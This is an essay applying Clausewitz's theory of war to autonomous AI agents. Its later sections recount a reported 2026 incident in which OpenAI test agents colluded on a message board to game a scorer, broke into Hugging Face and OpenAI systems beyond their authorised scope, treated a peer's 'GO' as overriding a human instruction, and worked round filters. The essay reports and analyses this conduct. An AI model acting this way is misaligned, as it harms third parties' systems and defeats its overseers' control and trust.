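# Whether wars waged by or against autonomous AI agents fall outside Clausewitz's theory of war

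## What must be true of a fight for Clausewitz to call it war?

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) was a Prussian general and the author of *On War*, a long treatise on what war is and why it rarely goes as planned. He first saw combat at thirteen, was captured by the French after Prussia's collapse in 1806, and left the Prussian army for the Russian one in 1812 because his king had agreed to lend Napoleon a corps. He never finished the book, which his widow, Marie, published from 1832 onwards, and soldiers and scholars have argued over it ever since. In *Clausewitz and His Works*, Bassford says the book spread through the American war colleges between 1976 and 1981 because of the defeat in Vietnam, since no other major military theorist had struggled so seriously with a war whose military and political sides had become disconnected.

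Clausewitz wrote about fights between people. Engineers now build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that can pursue a goal for long stretches without further instruction, which raises a possibility he had no reason to consider, that an enemy could itself be an AI system fighting for ends no person gave it. Whether such a fight would be a war matters because deterrence, negotiation and the law of war all assume an opponent that wants something and takes account of what others do. Clausewitz's theory is the usual starting point for defining that kind of opponent.

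Clausewitz never listed the conditions a fight must meet to count as war. He wrote about how wars work, for readers he could trust to recognise one, so any test has to come from passages he wrote for other reasons.

### Force, and what the force is for

Near the start of Book 1, chapter 1, Clausewitz defines war as "an act of force to compel our enemy to do our will" (in the wording Bassford uses). He pictures it as a pair of wrestlers, each trying to throw the other. English translators usually translate his word, *Zweikampf*, as "duel", but it literally means "two-struggle", and Bassford thinks "duel" is a poor substitute. Duellists stand apart and rely mostly on skill, while wrestlers grip each other at many points and each man's balance depends on what the other does.

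Clausewitz distinguished three elements within his definition of war. Force is the means, and the purpose (*Zweck*) is what a belligerent wants from the war. Between them is the aim (*Ziel*), the military result that will make the enemy give way. In the abstract, the aim is always to leave the enemy unable to resist, since an enemy who can still resist has no need to obey. In real wars, the aim is more or less ambitious depending on what the belligerent demands.

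Napoleon's invasion of Russia shows that a military success can fail to achieve its political purpose. He took Moscow, but as Clausewitz remarks in *On War, vol. 3*, the city and half of Russia were worth nothing to him unless they brought the peace he wanted. The Russian army survived, the tsar did not sue for peace, and a brilliant military result proved useless and then fatal. Frederick the Great, by contrast, pushed into Austrian territory several times in the 1740s and 1750s without intending to overthrow Austria. He wanted time and strength, so he could stop without defeating his own purpose.

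We need to ask what an attacker is trying to break and what it hopes to gain by breaking it. An attacker might have a precise target but no further aim. We also need to ask these questions about each side separately because, as Bassford points out, objectives belong to the parties and not to the war itself, and the parties' objectives may differ.

### An opponent who reacts

In Book 2, chapter 3 of *On War*, Clausewitz argues that war is part of social life rather than an art or a science. He describes it as a clash of great interests that people settle by bloodshed, and says it most resembles commerce and politics. War differs from the arts in what the will acts on. The mechanical arts work on dead matter, and the fine arts work on human minds and feelings, which are alive but yielding, while in war the will acts against "a living and reacting force".

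Clausewitz's immediate target was military writers who hoped to find laws of war like the laws of mechanics. Such laws fail because of reciprocity, meaning that each belligerent acts on an opponent who reacts with a will of its own.

Clausewitz's argument depends more on the word "reacting" than on "living", although "living" could seem to exclude machines. The audience for a painting is also living, but he still distinguishes painting from war because the audience does not resist. A strict reader may insist that life is necessary even if it is not sufficient, and nothing in the chapter refutes that. The emphasis on reaction also underlies his later remark that war begins with the defender rather than the invader.

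Reciprocity also explains why wars tend to grow. Neither side knows exactly how much the other is demanding or how hard it will resist, and too little effort may do actual harm, so each tries to outdo the other. Clausewitz argues in Book 8 that this would drive both sides to their utmost exertion if nothing limited it. The purpose of the war limits it. A government that wants a frontier district has some idea of what the district is worth and limits its effort accordingly. Without a purpose, each side would still have reason to outdo the other, but nothing would hold the escalation back.

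### Grammar and logic

The best-known claim in *On War* is that war continues policy by other means, though scholars still dispute whether Clausewitz meant "policy" or "politics", since the German word *Politik* covers both. He states the claim most fully in Book 8, chapter 6B, where he argues that political relations continue during war, contrary to the common belief that war replaces them with something lawless. Governments stop exchanging notes but go on dealing with one another through fighting, which he describes as another kind of writing. War therefore has "a grammar of its own, but its logic is not peculiar to itself".

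Grammar here means the know-how of fighting, which stays much the same whatever the war is about. Clausewitz says that nobody posts a sentry or sends out a patrol for political reasons. Logic means the reasons for fighting, which also determine how hard to fight and when to stop, and which come from outside the fighting itself. *Logic and Grammar* (Saunders 2020) cites the historian Hew Strachan for the view that even strategy, as Clausewitz used the term, belongs to grammar. On that view, a belligerent could be a superb strategist and still lack logic in this sense.

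Clausewitz says that separating war from politics leaves "a senseless thing without an object". Saunders quotes Strachan, who concludes in a discussion of the American "war on terror" that a struggle against an adversary without purpose would be war "only metaphorically".

In the same chapter, Clausewitz allows that the political point of view might vanish entirely when fighting starts, but only in "Wars of life and death, from pure hatred". He immediately sets this case aside because real wars express policy, but he still calls these contests wars. He makes the remark as a concession on the way to another point, so it would be rash to rely heavily on it. Anyone who wants to count a purposeless war of extermination as Clausewitzian can cite this remark and the abstract model of unlimited violence in Book 1, which Clausewitz thought could never occur.

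Reading "policy" as "cool calculation" would also be a mistake. Bassford reads the famous line as one half of an argument in which Clausewitz first tries out the idea that war is nothing but force, then answers it with the idea that war is an instrument of policy, and finally combines the two in what he calls a trinity. Its three tendencies are present in every war: hostile passion, which he treats as a blind natural force; chance, which gives scope to courage and talent; and subordination to policy, which makes war subject to reason. He associates passion more with the people, chance more with the commander and the army, and policy more with the government, though each tendency affects all of them. Their proportions keep changing, which he illustrates with an object that swings among three magnets without repeating its path. He warns that a theory that ignores any of the three is useless.

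### Five conditions

From these passages one can put together five conditions that a fight must meet to be a war in Clausewitz's sense.

1. Violence. Someone uses force against an opponent, or threatens it credibly. This is explicit in the definition.
2. Opposed wills. Each side wants something that the other refuses. This too is explicit, since there is nobody to compel otherwise.
3. A purpose beyond the fighting. The belligerent wants some state of affairs that the fighting is supposed to bring about. Clausewitz says so outright in Book 8, with the exception for pure hatred noted above.
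4. A collective that can hold a purpose. The belligerent is a group, or acts for one. This is an inference.
5. Reciprocity. Each side adapts to what the other does. Clausewitz states it in Book 2, as a description of war rather than as a test of what counts.

Clausewitz counted the threat of force as a form of violence. Bassford notes that Clausewitz compared actual bloodshed to the occasional cash payment in a business that normally runs on credit, so an army that manoeuvres its enemy into surrender without a battle has still been at war. Clausewitz concedes that when motives are weak enough, war dwindles into threats and negotiation and the theory risks losing its subject, but he still counts these cases as war.

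Reciprocity is a more demanding condition than opposed wills. People killed in their sleep have wills opposed to their killer's, but they do not react, and nothing they might have done affects how the killing goes.

The collective condition has the least support. Clausewitz's bare definition doesn't mention groups, and his two wrestlers are individuals. The condition comes instead from his account of policy. In Book 8 he takes policy to reconcile all the interests of a community and represent them towards other states, and he says it is nothing in itself apart from that. If the logic of war comes from policy, and policy represents a community, then a belligerent has to be a community or the agent of one. Clausewitz never draws that conclusion explicitly, but Compagnoni (2023) draws a similar one in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*. He splits the definition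 into violence, purpose and a "social element", which he says requires war to happen between organised groups with a shared understanding of reality. For this he cites a work of political sociology by Miguel Centeno and Elaine Enriquez, not *On War*.

To judge by Clausewitz's account of the Middle Ages, a group needs very little unity to wage war. He describes the medieval state as a loose heap of forces with no real unity, which nobody could regard as an intelligent being acting by simple logical rules. For five centuries German emperors marched into Italy without making any substantial conquest, or even having one in view. Clausewitz calls these expeditions wars, and he refuses to dismiss them as a mere blunder because they had a hundred causes that later readers can only partly reconstruct. So "a collective that can hold a purpose" need not be a single mind with a consistent plan.

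Two members of the trinity, passion and chance, are missing from the list. Chance needs no separate entry, because opponents who react to each other with imperfect knowledge will face plenty of it. Passion is harder to leave out. Compagnoni, following the strategist Antulio Echevarria, separates hostile intention, without which no war occurs, from hostile feeling, which varies in strength and may be absent. On that reading, passion affects the character of a war but is not required for one. However, Clausewitz writes that when Italian cities hired mercenary captains, the *condottieri*, hatred became an article of trade, most of the combats were shams, and war "altered completely its nature". A reader who takes that literally might add passion as a further condition. Clausewitz nonetheless includes the mercenaries' wars in his survey of how different peoples have made war, which suggests that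 he saw them as poor examples of war more than as something else.

### Did the belligerent have to be a state?

If Clausewitz counted only fighting between states as war, a fight waged by an AI system would not qualify, and neither would one waged by a guerrilla band or a warlord. The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld has argued for this influential reading. *Strategic Theory and Clausewitz's Trinitarian Test* quotes van Creveld's charge that Clausewitz took it "almost for granted" that only violence waged by, for and against the state is war. Van Creveld bases this on a trinity of people, army and government. Bassford answers that this mistakes the actors for the tendencies that make up the trinity, which are passion, chance and reason. Clausewitz says only that each tendency concerns one set of actors "more" than the others.

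Clausewitz's survey of who has made war and why, in Book 8, chapter 3B, is better evidence than either man's reading of the trinity. The Tartars, whom he calls half-civilised, marched out as a whole nation, with wives and children, to find somewhere new to live and subdue or drive off whoever was there. The small republics of antiquity lay too close together and kept too many of their people out of the army to attempt much, so they laid waste the open country and took a few towns to gain some influence for the future. Feudal lords fought to punish an enemy, and because their vassals owed them only a short term of service, they carried off his cattle, burned his towns and went home. The belligerent begins to look like a modern state only with the cabinets of the eighteenth century, when he thought war had become a somewhat more vigorous form of diplomacy, before the French Revolution brought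 in the whole nation.

Clausewitz says that different belligerents carry on war in their own way and for different aims. A migrating people has no foreign ministry, and a feuding baron has no state in the modern sense, but both make war.

Some evidence supports Van Creveld. When Clausewitz explains policy in chapter 6B, his examples are governments and cabinets, and he writes as a servant of a government. Bassford also regards the part of Book 8 that contains the survey as an older layer of the manuscript, because it still uses the notion of "absolute war", which Clausewitz was outgrowing. But that notion was a scale for measuring how fierce wars are, and nothing indicates that he was about to stop counting the Tartars among the peoples who wage war.

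Everyone on the list is human, and in the English translation used here, the heading of Clausewitz's section on war and social life in Book 2 calls war part of "the Intercourse of the Human Race". He chose those words to separate war from the arts and sciences and place it with trade and politics. He had no non-human candidate to exclude, so the phrase doesn't settle the question. He treats nomads and kings as belligerents of one kind, which shows that he cared little about how a belligerent was organised. He never had occasion to say whether he would have cared about its species, or its lack of one.

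### AI agents, and three kinds of fight

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps that it chooses itself, using tools or other systems. Asked to repair a faulty program, for instance, it decides which files to read, runs commands, looks at the results and tries something else. The goal normally comes from a person, but developers shape these systems by training, which can instil a goal that resembles the intended one without matching it. An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its makers or users intend. It is a rogue AI when it acts outside the control of any person or state. A misaligned system is not a rogue AI while it remains under its owner's control, which may be for years.

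The important distinction for the theory of war is between a belligerent and what it uses. Clausewitz drew this distinction himself when discussing allied troops. He writes that if a state simply handed over the ten or twenty thousand men it had promised an ally, one could regard them as a subsidised force for the ally to use as it needed. In practice, they usually came with their own commander, who answered to his own government and pursued the object it had set. So who sets the object matters more than who fights. We can classify the possible fights involving AI agents by the same criterion, and Compagnoni divides them in much the same way.

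In the most familiar kind of fight, a human belligerent, such as a state or a rebel movement, sends AI agents against its enemies, perhaps with very loose instructions. The people behind the agents supply the will, the purpose and the collective, and the agents are means, as artillery is. Baptiste Alloui-Cros, whose article prompted Compagnoni's, argued that AI leaves the nature of war unchanged because it is a tool and war is a human activity. He seems right about this kind of fight, almost by definition. Compagnoni worries that a system that acts faster than its masters can respond would weaken policy's control over a war once fighting began, but Clausewitz's readers are already familiar with wars that governments lost control of.

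An AI system that fights humanity, or some part of it, for ends that no human set is an independent AI belligerent, if it is a belligerent at all. A fight for ends that humans set could turn into one of this kind halfway through, without any visible change in the weapons or targets, if the agents that a state had sent out began to pursue an object of their own. The humans under attack have wills and purposes, and they will react if they get the chance. Humanity as a whole has no cabinet, but neither did the Tartars, and the standard that Clausewitz applied to medieval kingdoms is not hard to meet. Most of the doubt is about whether the attacker's goal amounts to a purpose in his sense, and whether there is anything collective about the attacker.

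Compagnoni asks these questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability across most kinds of intellectual work, and singles out super-intelligence and consciousness as the two developments that could change what war is. Neither is among the five conditions. Consciousness may matter if nothing can have a will without it, but that would need an argument. Super-intelligence seems irrelevant, since the feudal levies that burned a neighbour's town and went home fought wars without it.

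In the remaining kind of fight, AI systems fight each other and no human takes part. The heading in Book 2 matters most here. When an AI system attacks people, at least one side is human, so a generous reader can still call the struggle human intercourse that has gone badly wrong. That reading has no basis when both sides are AI systems, and machines must then meet all five conditions.

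## Have AI systems already attacked anyone for ends of their own?

AI weapons have killed people whom no human had singled out, but they did so on behalf of states that were already at war. Separately, AI agents have broken into a company's computers without anyone telling them to, in pursuit of an end that nobody had set for them. They hurt no one and demanded nothing, so it is hard to call their attack an act of war.

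### Weapons that pick their own targets

In mid-2024, Ukraine reportedly sent ten small drones to the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and let their software choose targets. The story came out only in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Human pilots then flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds "if confirmed", which seems right because the story relies so heavily on a manufacturer's account.

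Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a more recent case, in which a Russian drone flying with no link to an operator killed three civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near where the civilians were sheltering. He asks who intended those deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

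That is a serious question in criminal law, where the intention behind a particular attack matters. Clausewitz's theory concerns the purpose of a war and its military aim, which are both decided well above the choice of a target. Gunners who shell a wood don't choose which soldiers die in it either, and nobody concludes that the shells had ends of their own. Russia wanted something from Ukraine and hoped to get it by wearing down Ukraine's ability to resist. It sent a drone to burn some fuel as a small part of that effort, and the software determined only where the explosion would happen.

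The US Army wants AI agents that can find their own way through an adversary's computer networks and "neutralize" targets there. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, reports on documents about the programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, which Army Cyber Command is running and which is still at an early stage. Neutralizing could mean disabling a threat, temporarily or completely, or deleting it. The Army told potential contractors that the missions would be mainly offensive. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that such a mandate is "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets.

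If Krueger is right and one of these agents wrecks the network of a hospital in a neutral country, that would be a disaster and possibly a crime, but the agent would still be a weapon that hit the wrong target, not a belligerent. The case is harder if an agent's mandate is so wide that it decides for itself what counts as a threat. But as long as the Army decides whom it is fighting and why, the agent's decision seems to belong to the grammar of war and not to its logic. Generals have always had that much latitude. The agent would become a belligerent only if it changed what the fighting was for.

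### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest case so far began as a test that OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent had to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof of success. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw did not let anyone reach the flag, and the agents had no safe way to give up.

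The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and their chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. METR bases its statements about what an agent believed or wanted on those notes.

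From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. On 8 July, one agent that was stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages for others on shared infrastructure, and asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

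The agents quickly worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer, the software that would grade them, would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to get round this check, although OpenAI's version did not include it and they could have passed by submitting the flag.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, describes the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of that effort. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and the agents were looking for private material there that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working credentials exposed on the internet. It found a security flaw the next morning, and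 hundreds of agents left their other work to join the attack. About 700 took part in all. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

METR acknowledges the limits of its account. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and had the right to redact non-public information, although METR states that its report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover earlier message boards, which agents had been using since May, or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. METR also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

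METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and they cannot rule out that it lied. METR's counts of agents are fairly reliable because it could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, but its figures on motives are less reliable.

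### Did a human set the end after all?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought the agents had done as they were told. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He adds that cheating was its way out. He spoke in July, about five weeks before METR published its findings, but his objection is still a good one. OpenAI gave every agent a task, and the agent's interest in the scorer came from that task.

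However, the instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw. METR found no agent that thought the attack was part of the job, and many noted that it was not. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents also spent their effort on projects that could not help with their own tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

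Woodward's description fits a single agent better than it fits the group. OpenAI gave each agent a task but gave the group none, since it did not intend there to be a group. The goal of fooling the scorer on everyone's behalf developed on the message board, as a distorted version of something humans had asked for. Most such ends may arise this way, because developers train these systems on human goals.

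In practice, the agents were a rogue AI for about a week and a half, until OpenAI began to shut the test down on 19 July. They still depended on computers that OpenAI powered and could switch off, though OpenAI did not know they were attacking anyone. The attack had already faded when so many of them stopped at once.

### Violence

The security scholar Thomas Rid draws on Clausewitz in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article and later a book, to set out three criteria for an act of war. The act must be violent, which for Rid means at least potentially lethal. It must also be political and a means to some further end. He argued that no cyberattack had ever met all three and that none was likely to.

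The main reply came from Stone (2013), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, which Rid's publisher now prints as an epilogue to Rid's book. Stone says Rid conflates force, violence and lethality. Clausewitz defined war as an act of physical force, which can break things as well as kill people. Stone's example is two American bombing raids on the German town of Schweinfurt in 1943. The first killed 203 people on the ground and the second killed 276, but the target was the town's ball-bearing factories, and the planners didn't need to kill anyone. If war had to be lethal, Stone argues, the raids would not count as acts of war. He adds that technology can turn a very small force into great violence. A stiletto does this by concentrating a gentle push on a tiny point, and a few keystrokes could do it by setting off a destructive chain of events.

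Schweinfurt is a weaker example than Stone needs, because Rid asks only that an act be potentially lethal, and bombing a town is. But Stone's general point still holds, since an enemy who destroyed every power station in a country without killing anyone would surely be waging war. Rid (2013), in *More Attacks, Less Violence*, answers that code carries no explosive charge. It can only turn the energy in a target system against that system, and it can harm a person only through a machine. He thinks that cyberattacks have on the whole made sabotage and espionage less violent. Even if he is right, this does not refute Stone, who claims only that a cyberattack could be an act of war.

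The attack on Hugging Face fails even Stone's generous version of the test, and looks more like burglary or espionage. The agents took credentials, ran their own commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. One agent noticed it could restart or delete the company's machines and held back on ethical grounds, though it kept using its stolen access. Neither METR nor OpenAI describes any physical damage. The agents did not threaten any either, though Clausewitz would have counted a threat.

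Rid and Stone also disagree about attribution. Stone quotes Rid's claim that every act of war in history was eventually traced to one side, and replies that Clausewitz's definition does not require this. In this case, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. That attribution settled very little, because OpenAI had not wanted the attack and did not know it was happening.

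### Opposed wills, and a purpose

The agents tried to get into Hugging Face against the company's wishes, so the two had opposed wills, but only in the thin sense that a burglar and a householder do. Clausewitz's definition requires an attempt to compel the opponent, and the agents did not try to make Hugging Face do anything. They sought information without the company's consent. Some had first asked for access to private datasets in the ordinary way, and a few of those requests succeeded. Once the attack was under way, the agents made no demands, so Hugging Face could not have ended it by conceding something.

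Rid's second criterion, that an attack serve a purpose beyond the fighting, is easier to establish. METR had its AI analysts classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. The reasons included information about the scorer or access to it for 97 agents, solutions to the tasks or records of earlier attempts for 89, and shared infrastructure or credentials for 66. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, but the messages it quotes show the same motive. The attack meets the criterion because it was a means to these ends.

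Breaking into Hugging Face was also a poor means to the agents' end. Many had no clear idea how it would help and only hoped to find something useful. They got deep into the company's systems but did not find what they were looking for, and by OpenAI's account their scores did not improve. Poor results don't count against them as belligerents, any more than they did against Clausewitz's German emperors in Italy. A separate problem is whether passing a test could ever be a political purpose, which both Rid's third criterion and Clausewitz's account of policy would require.

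### A collective

The evidence is strongest for this condition. The agent that founded the message board soon passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more computing budget left. The newcomer became the board's chief coordinator before the attack. It sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed work on to others. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. Other coordinators took over for the attack itself.

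The agents also developed rules. They named owners for shared work and used words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, heard no objections and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked it. In another case, an agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email because it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan, although both were working from a computer that agents had broken into. The rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for anyone to veto a risky step and then went ahead, and others complained that their peers had overwritten their work or ignored requests to pause.

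Some of the group's projects needed volunteers, for example to run an experiment that would probably ruin the volunteer's own chance of passing but could teach the others something about the scorer. Recruiting agents looked for candidates with little budget left and pressed them to keep their promises. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

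Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, warns against seeing a soldier's devotion in this, because nothing in the incident justifies attributing loyalty or a fear of death to these systems. An agent can accept the end of its own run without any human trait, by calculating that the group will gain from it. She finds that more troubling than malice would be, because a "kamikaze logic" had emerged that no human operator seems to have specified.

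METR's details mostly support Csernatoni. Many of the volunteers thought they had already spoiled their own results by seeing a flag that the group had obtained by cheating, so they had little left to lose. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments withdrew from its own version at the last minute, because the risk to its task outweighed the benefit to the others. METR classified the motives of 100 agents, and helping peers was among them for only 21. Csernatoni goes a little beyond this evidence when she writes that an agent's termination could serve the "survival" of the wider system, since the agents mainly wanted information about a scorer.

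Clausewitz's theory requires a group that can hold a purpose, and this one kept its purpose despite dissent and while its members came and went. The theory doesn't require the loyalty that Csernatoni rules out, and Clausewitz's mercenary captains had little of it. OpenAI quotes agents that looked at the board and left, one of them with the words "clearly unethical. We won't." But over 90% of the board's established members joined the attack. METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

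Two things weaken this evidence. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model with similar tasks, so they could agree without first reconciling different interests, which Clausewitz thought was the purpose of policy. OpenAI also believes that their habit of cooperating spread from training in which agents were supposed to work as a team. Neither point shows that the group was unreal, since soldiers in an army are also drilled to act together.

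### An opponent who reacts

The agents did adapt, and when an automated filter rejected something, they often looked for a way past it. But METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, and the clearest examples were minor, such as bland labels on malicious files. The opponent they thought about most was a scorer they imagined to be suspicious, and they planned around its suspicions for days. That scorer did not exist, so the agents were not struggling with a real opponent, as Clausewitz's wrestlers are.

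Hugging Face responded by revoking the stolen credentials and cutting off access. One agent recognised that it no longer had permission, guessed that the service was down for maintenance or overwhelmed with traffic, and decided to wait until it recovered. If that reaction was typical, the agents did not realise that Hugging Face was acting against them, though this was the only real countermove in the affair.

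OpenAI and its agents came slightly closer to a contest. In early July OpenAI's security team closed off a route that the agents had been exploiting and rebuilt the affected system, which wiped an earlier message board. Agents launched after the repair had built a new one by 8 July. From 13 to 19 July, agents worked their way into OpenAI's internal networks until a security alert led the company to start stopping the test runs. The agents do not seem to have been countering OpenAI's moves, though an outsider could read the events that way. Those that built the second board were new, and METR's record shows that the agent that founded it stumbled on the idea while looking for help with its task. OpenAI's account describes no attempt to resist the shutdown.

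### Could it happen inside an army?

Csernatoni wants defence establishments to act before swarms of agents enter chains of command, and the Hugging Face case is a specific reason to do so. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on the company's systems but stopped, noting that it should not do real harm to infrastructure outside its task. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, even though a human instruction ruled the action out.

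Military agents that took orders from each other in this way could drift from the object their government had set. How likely that is depends a good deal on the setting. OpenAI ran the July test without the protections it uses for customers. It found afterwards that the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they worked under ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. But those instructions are meant to keep a system from attacking anything, so an army that deploys hacking agents would have to remove some of those instructions.

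## Can an AI system have a political purpose?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted to pass a test, which is a purpose but not obviously a political one. Whether an AI system could wage war therefore depends partly on what Clausewitz meant by *Politik*, which can mean either "policy" or "politics". Hew Strachan points out in *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (The American Interest, 2007) that Clausewitz defined strategy and tactics early in his career and kept to those definitions, but never adequately defined *Politik*, although he realized in 1827 how much it could explain.

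Most English-speaking students know *On War* from the 1976 translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, who usually used "policy" for *Politik*. Strachan thinks this narrowed Clausewitz's meaning, because "policy" suggests direction and clear intent, while politics is adversarial and messy, much like war. In passages reproduced in Zenpundit's *Bassford’s Dynamic Trinitarianism, Part II*, Bassford describes politics as the process by which any society, whether a family, a tribe or the international community, distributes power. It always involves several parties, who compete and sometimes compromise. Policy, in his account, is one party's reasoned attempt to use its power for some purpose. Bassford thinks Clausewitz moved between these senses without warning and trusted his readers to notice.

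On Bassford's definitions, a single AI system could have a policy, and it would be engaged in politics with people as soon as it began to compete with them for power. Other readings of Clausewitz are stricter. If politics means dealings between human communities, no AI system can have a political purpose of its own. If policy is the work of any intelligence that directs a fight towards an end outside it, some AI systems probably could have one. If that intelligence must also be conscious and have chosen the end freely, nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system qualifies.

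### Dealings between human communities

The best evidence that politics has to be human is in Book 2, where Clausewitz calls business a conflict of human interests and activities and says that state policy is much the same thing on a larger scale. He calls policy "the womb in which War is developed", where the outlines of a coming war already lie hidden. War therefore grows out of relations that people already have. In Book 1, Clausewitz uses a similar idea to explain why no war is an isolated act: neither side is an abstraction to the other, and each can judge what the other will want tomorrow from what it wants today.

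An AI system that turned against its owners might also have a long history with them, but as their product or assistant. It might never have traded, signed treaties or disputed borders with them, as communities do with one another.

Among Clausewitz scholars, Herberg-Rothe comes closest to this view in *Clausewitz's "Wondrous Trinity" as a Coordinate System of War and Violent Conflict* (2009). He takes *Politik* to mean any purposeful action by organised communities, and reduces the trinity to the formula "War is the violent fighting of communities." He concedes that this may be more his own creation than Clausewitz's. Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* describes the "politics" half of *Politik* as the workings of large-scale human interaction.

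Herberg-Rothe's evidence supports "community" much better than "human". He wants to replace Clausewitz's word "state" with "community" so that the theory can cover clans, religious movements and the followers of warlords. In his account, each of these groups has a shared purpose or identity and enough organisation to tell friend from foe. A group of AI systems might have these too. He also quotes Antulio Echevarria, who expects Clausewitz's ideas to remain valid as long as "states, drug lords, warrior clans, and terrorist groups" have a mind to wage war. Everyone on that list is human, but Echevarria seems to have picked them for their willingness to fight.

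Herberg-Rothe doubts that it is wise to call every culturally formed attitude of a community political. A scholar who does so may apply a modern concept to peoples it doesn't fit, such as the Tartars, and miss how their societies work. The danger must be greater with AI systems, because groups of them may resemble human communities only on the surface.

Human politics could explain an AI system's war even if the system had no politics of its own, but it would explain the war's causes without giving the war a purpose. Herberg-Rothe reports the French thinker Raymond Aron's distinction between subjective policy, the guiding intelligence of a particular actor, and objective politics, the whole social and political condition of a time. Clausewitz relied on something like the objective sense when he explained how the French Revolution had transformed war. If two governments raced to deploy AI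 systems that neither could control, and the systems attacked both countries, historians could explain the disaster by the politics of the time in the same way. An epidemic can also have political causes without having a purpose.

### The intelligence of a personified state

Book 1, chapter 1 describes policy in a way that depends much less on who has it. In sections 25 and 26, Clausewitz says that a war with powerful motives looks purely military because its military aim and political purpose nearly coincide. When the motives are weak, the aim and the purpose differ more, and the politics is obvious. He argues that both kinds of war are equally political if one regards state policy as "the intelligence of the personified State".

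Clausewitz asks the reader to imagine the state as a person and policy as that person's mind. That mind has to reckon with every situation the state may face, including those that call for a great war. Only someone who takes policy to mean cautious, dishonest cunning would think that a great war has less to do with policy than a smaller one does.

In section 23, Clausewitz had already said that a real war lasts long enough for "a guiding intelligence" to give it one direction or another. These passages describe policy by its function, which is to judge the situation, settle on an end and keep the fighting directed towards it. AI agents already do this in a modest way when they plan a task. Clausewitz doesn't mention a body or feelings here. He even had to pretend that the state had a mind, since it has none apart from the minds of the people in it, and this pretence might not be necessary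 with an AI system.

Wille (2020), in *Politik und ihre Grenzen in Clausewitz’ Denken über den Krieg*, reaches a similar view. Clausewitz says that only its violent means distinguish war from the rest of politics, so Wille takes what Clausewitz says about war in general and removes the violence. This leaves two or more actors working against each other, each trying to realise a will that it cannot fully reconcile with the others'. Wille adds that these actors set their own ends, which human nature does not dictate, and can later abandon them.

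Wille argues against critics who declared Clausewitz obsolete after the Cold War because the new wars seemed to be about hatred or greed rather than reasons of state. He replies that the people fighting these wars had ends they could state, whether national, religious or material, and that Clausewitz's concept requires nothing more. In his view, a war would be unpolitical only if the fighting was not a means to anything. But he treats Clausewitz's phrase about a conflict of human interests as close to a definition of politics, so he, like Clausewitz, was not considering machines.

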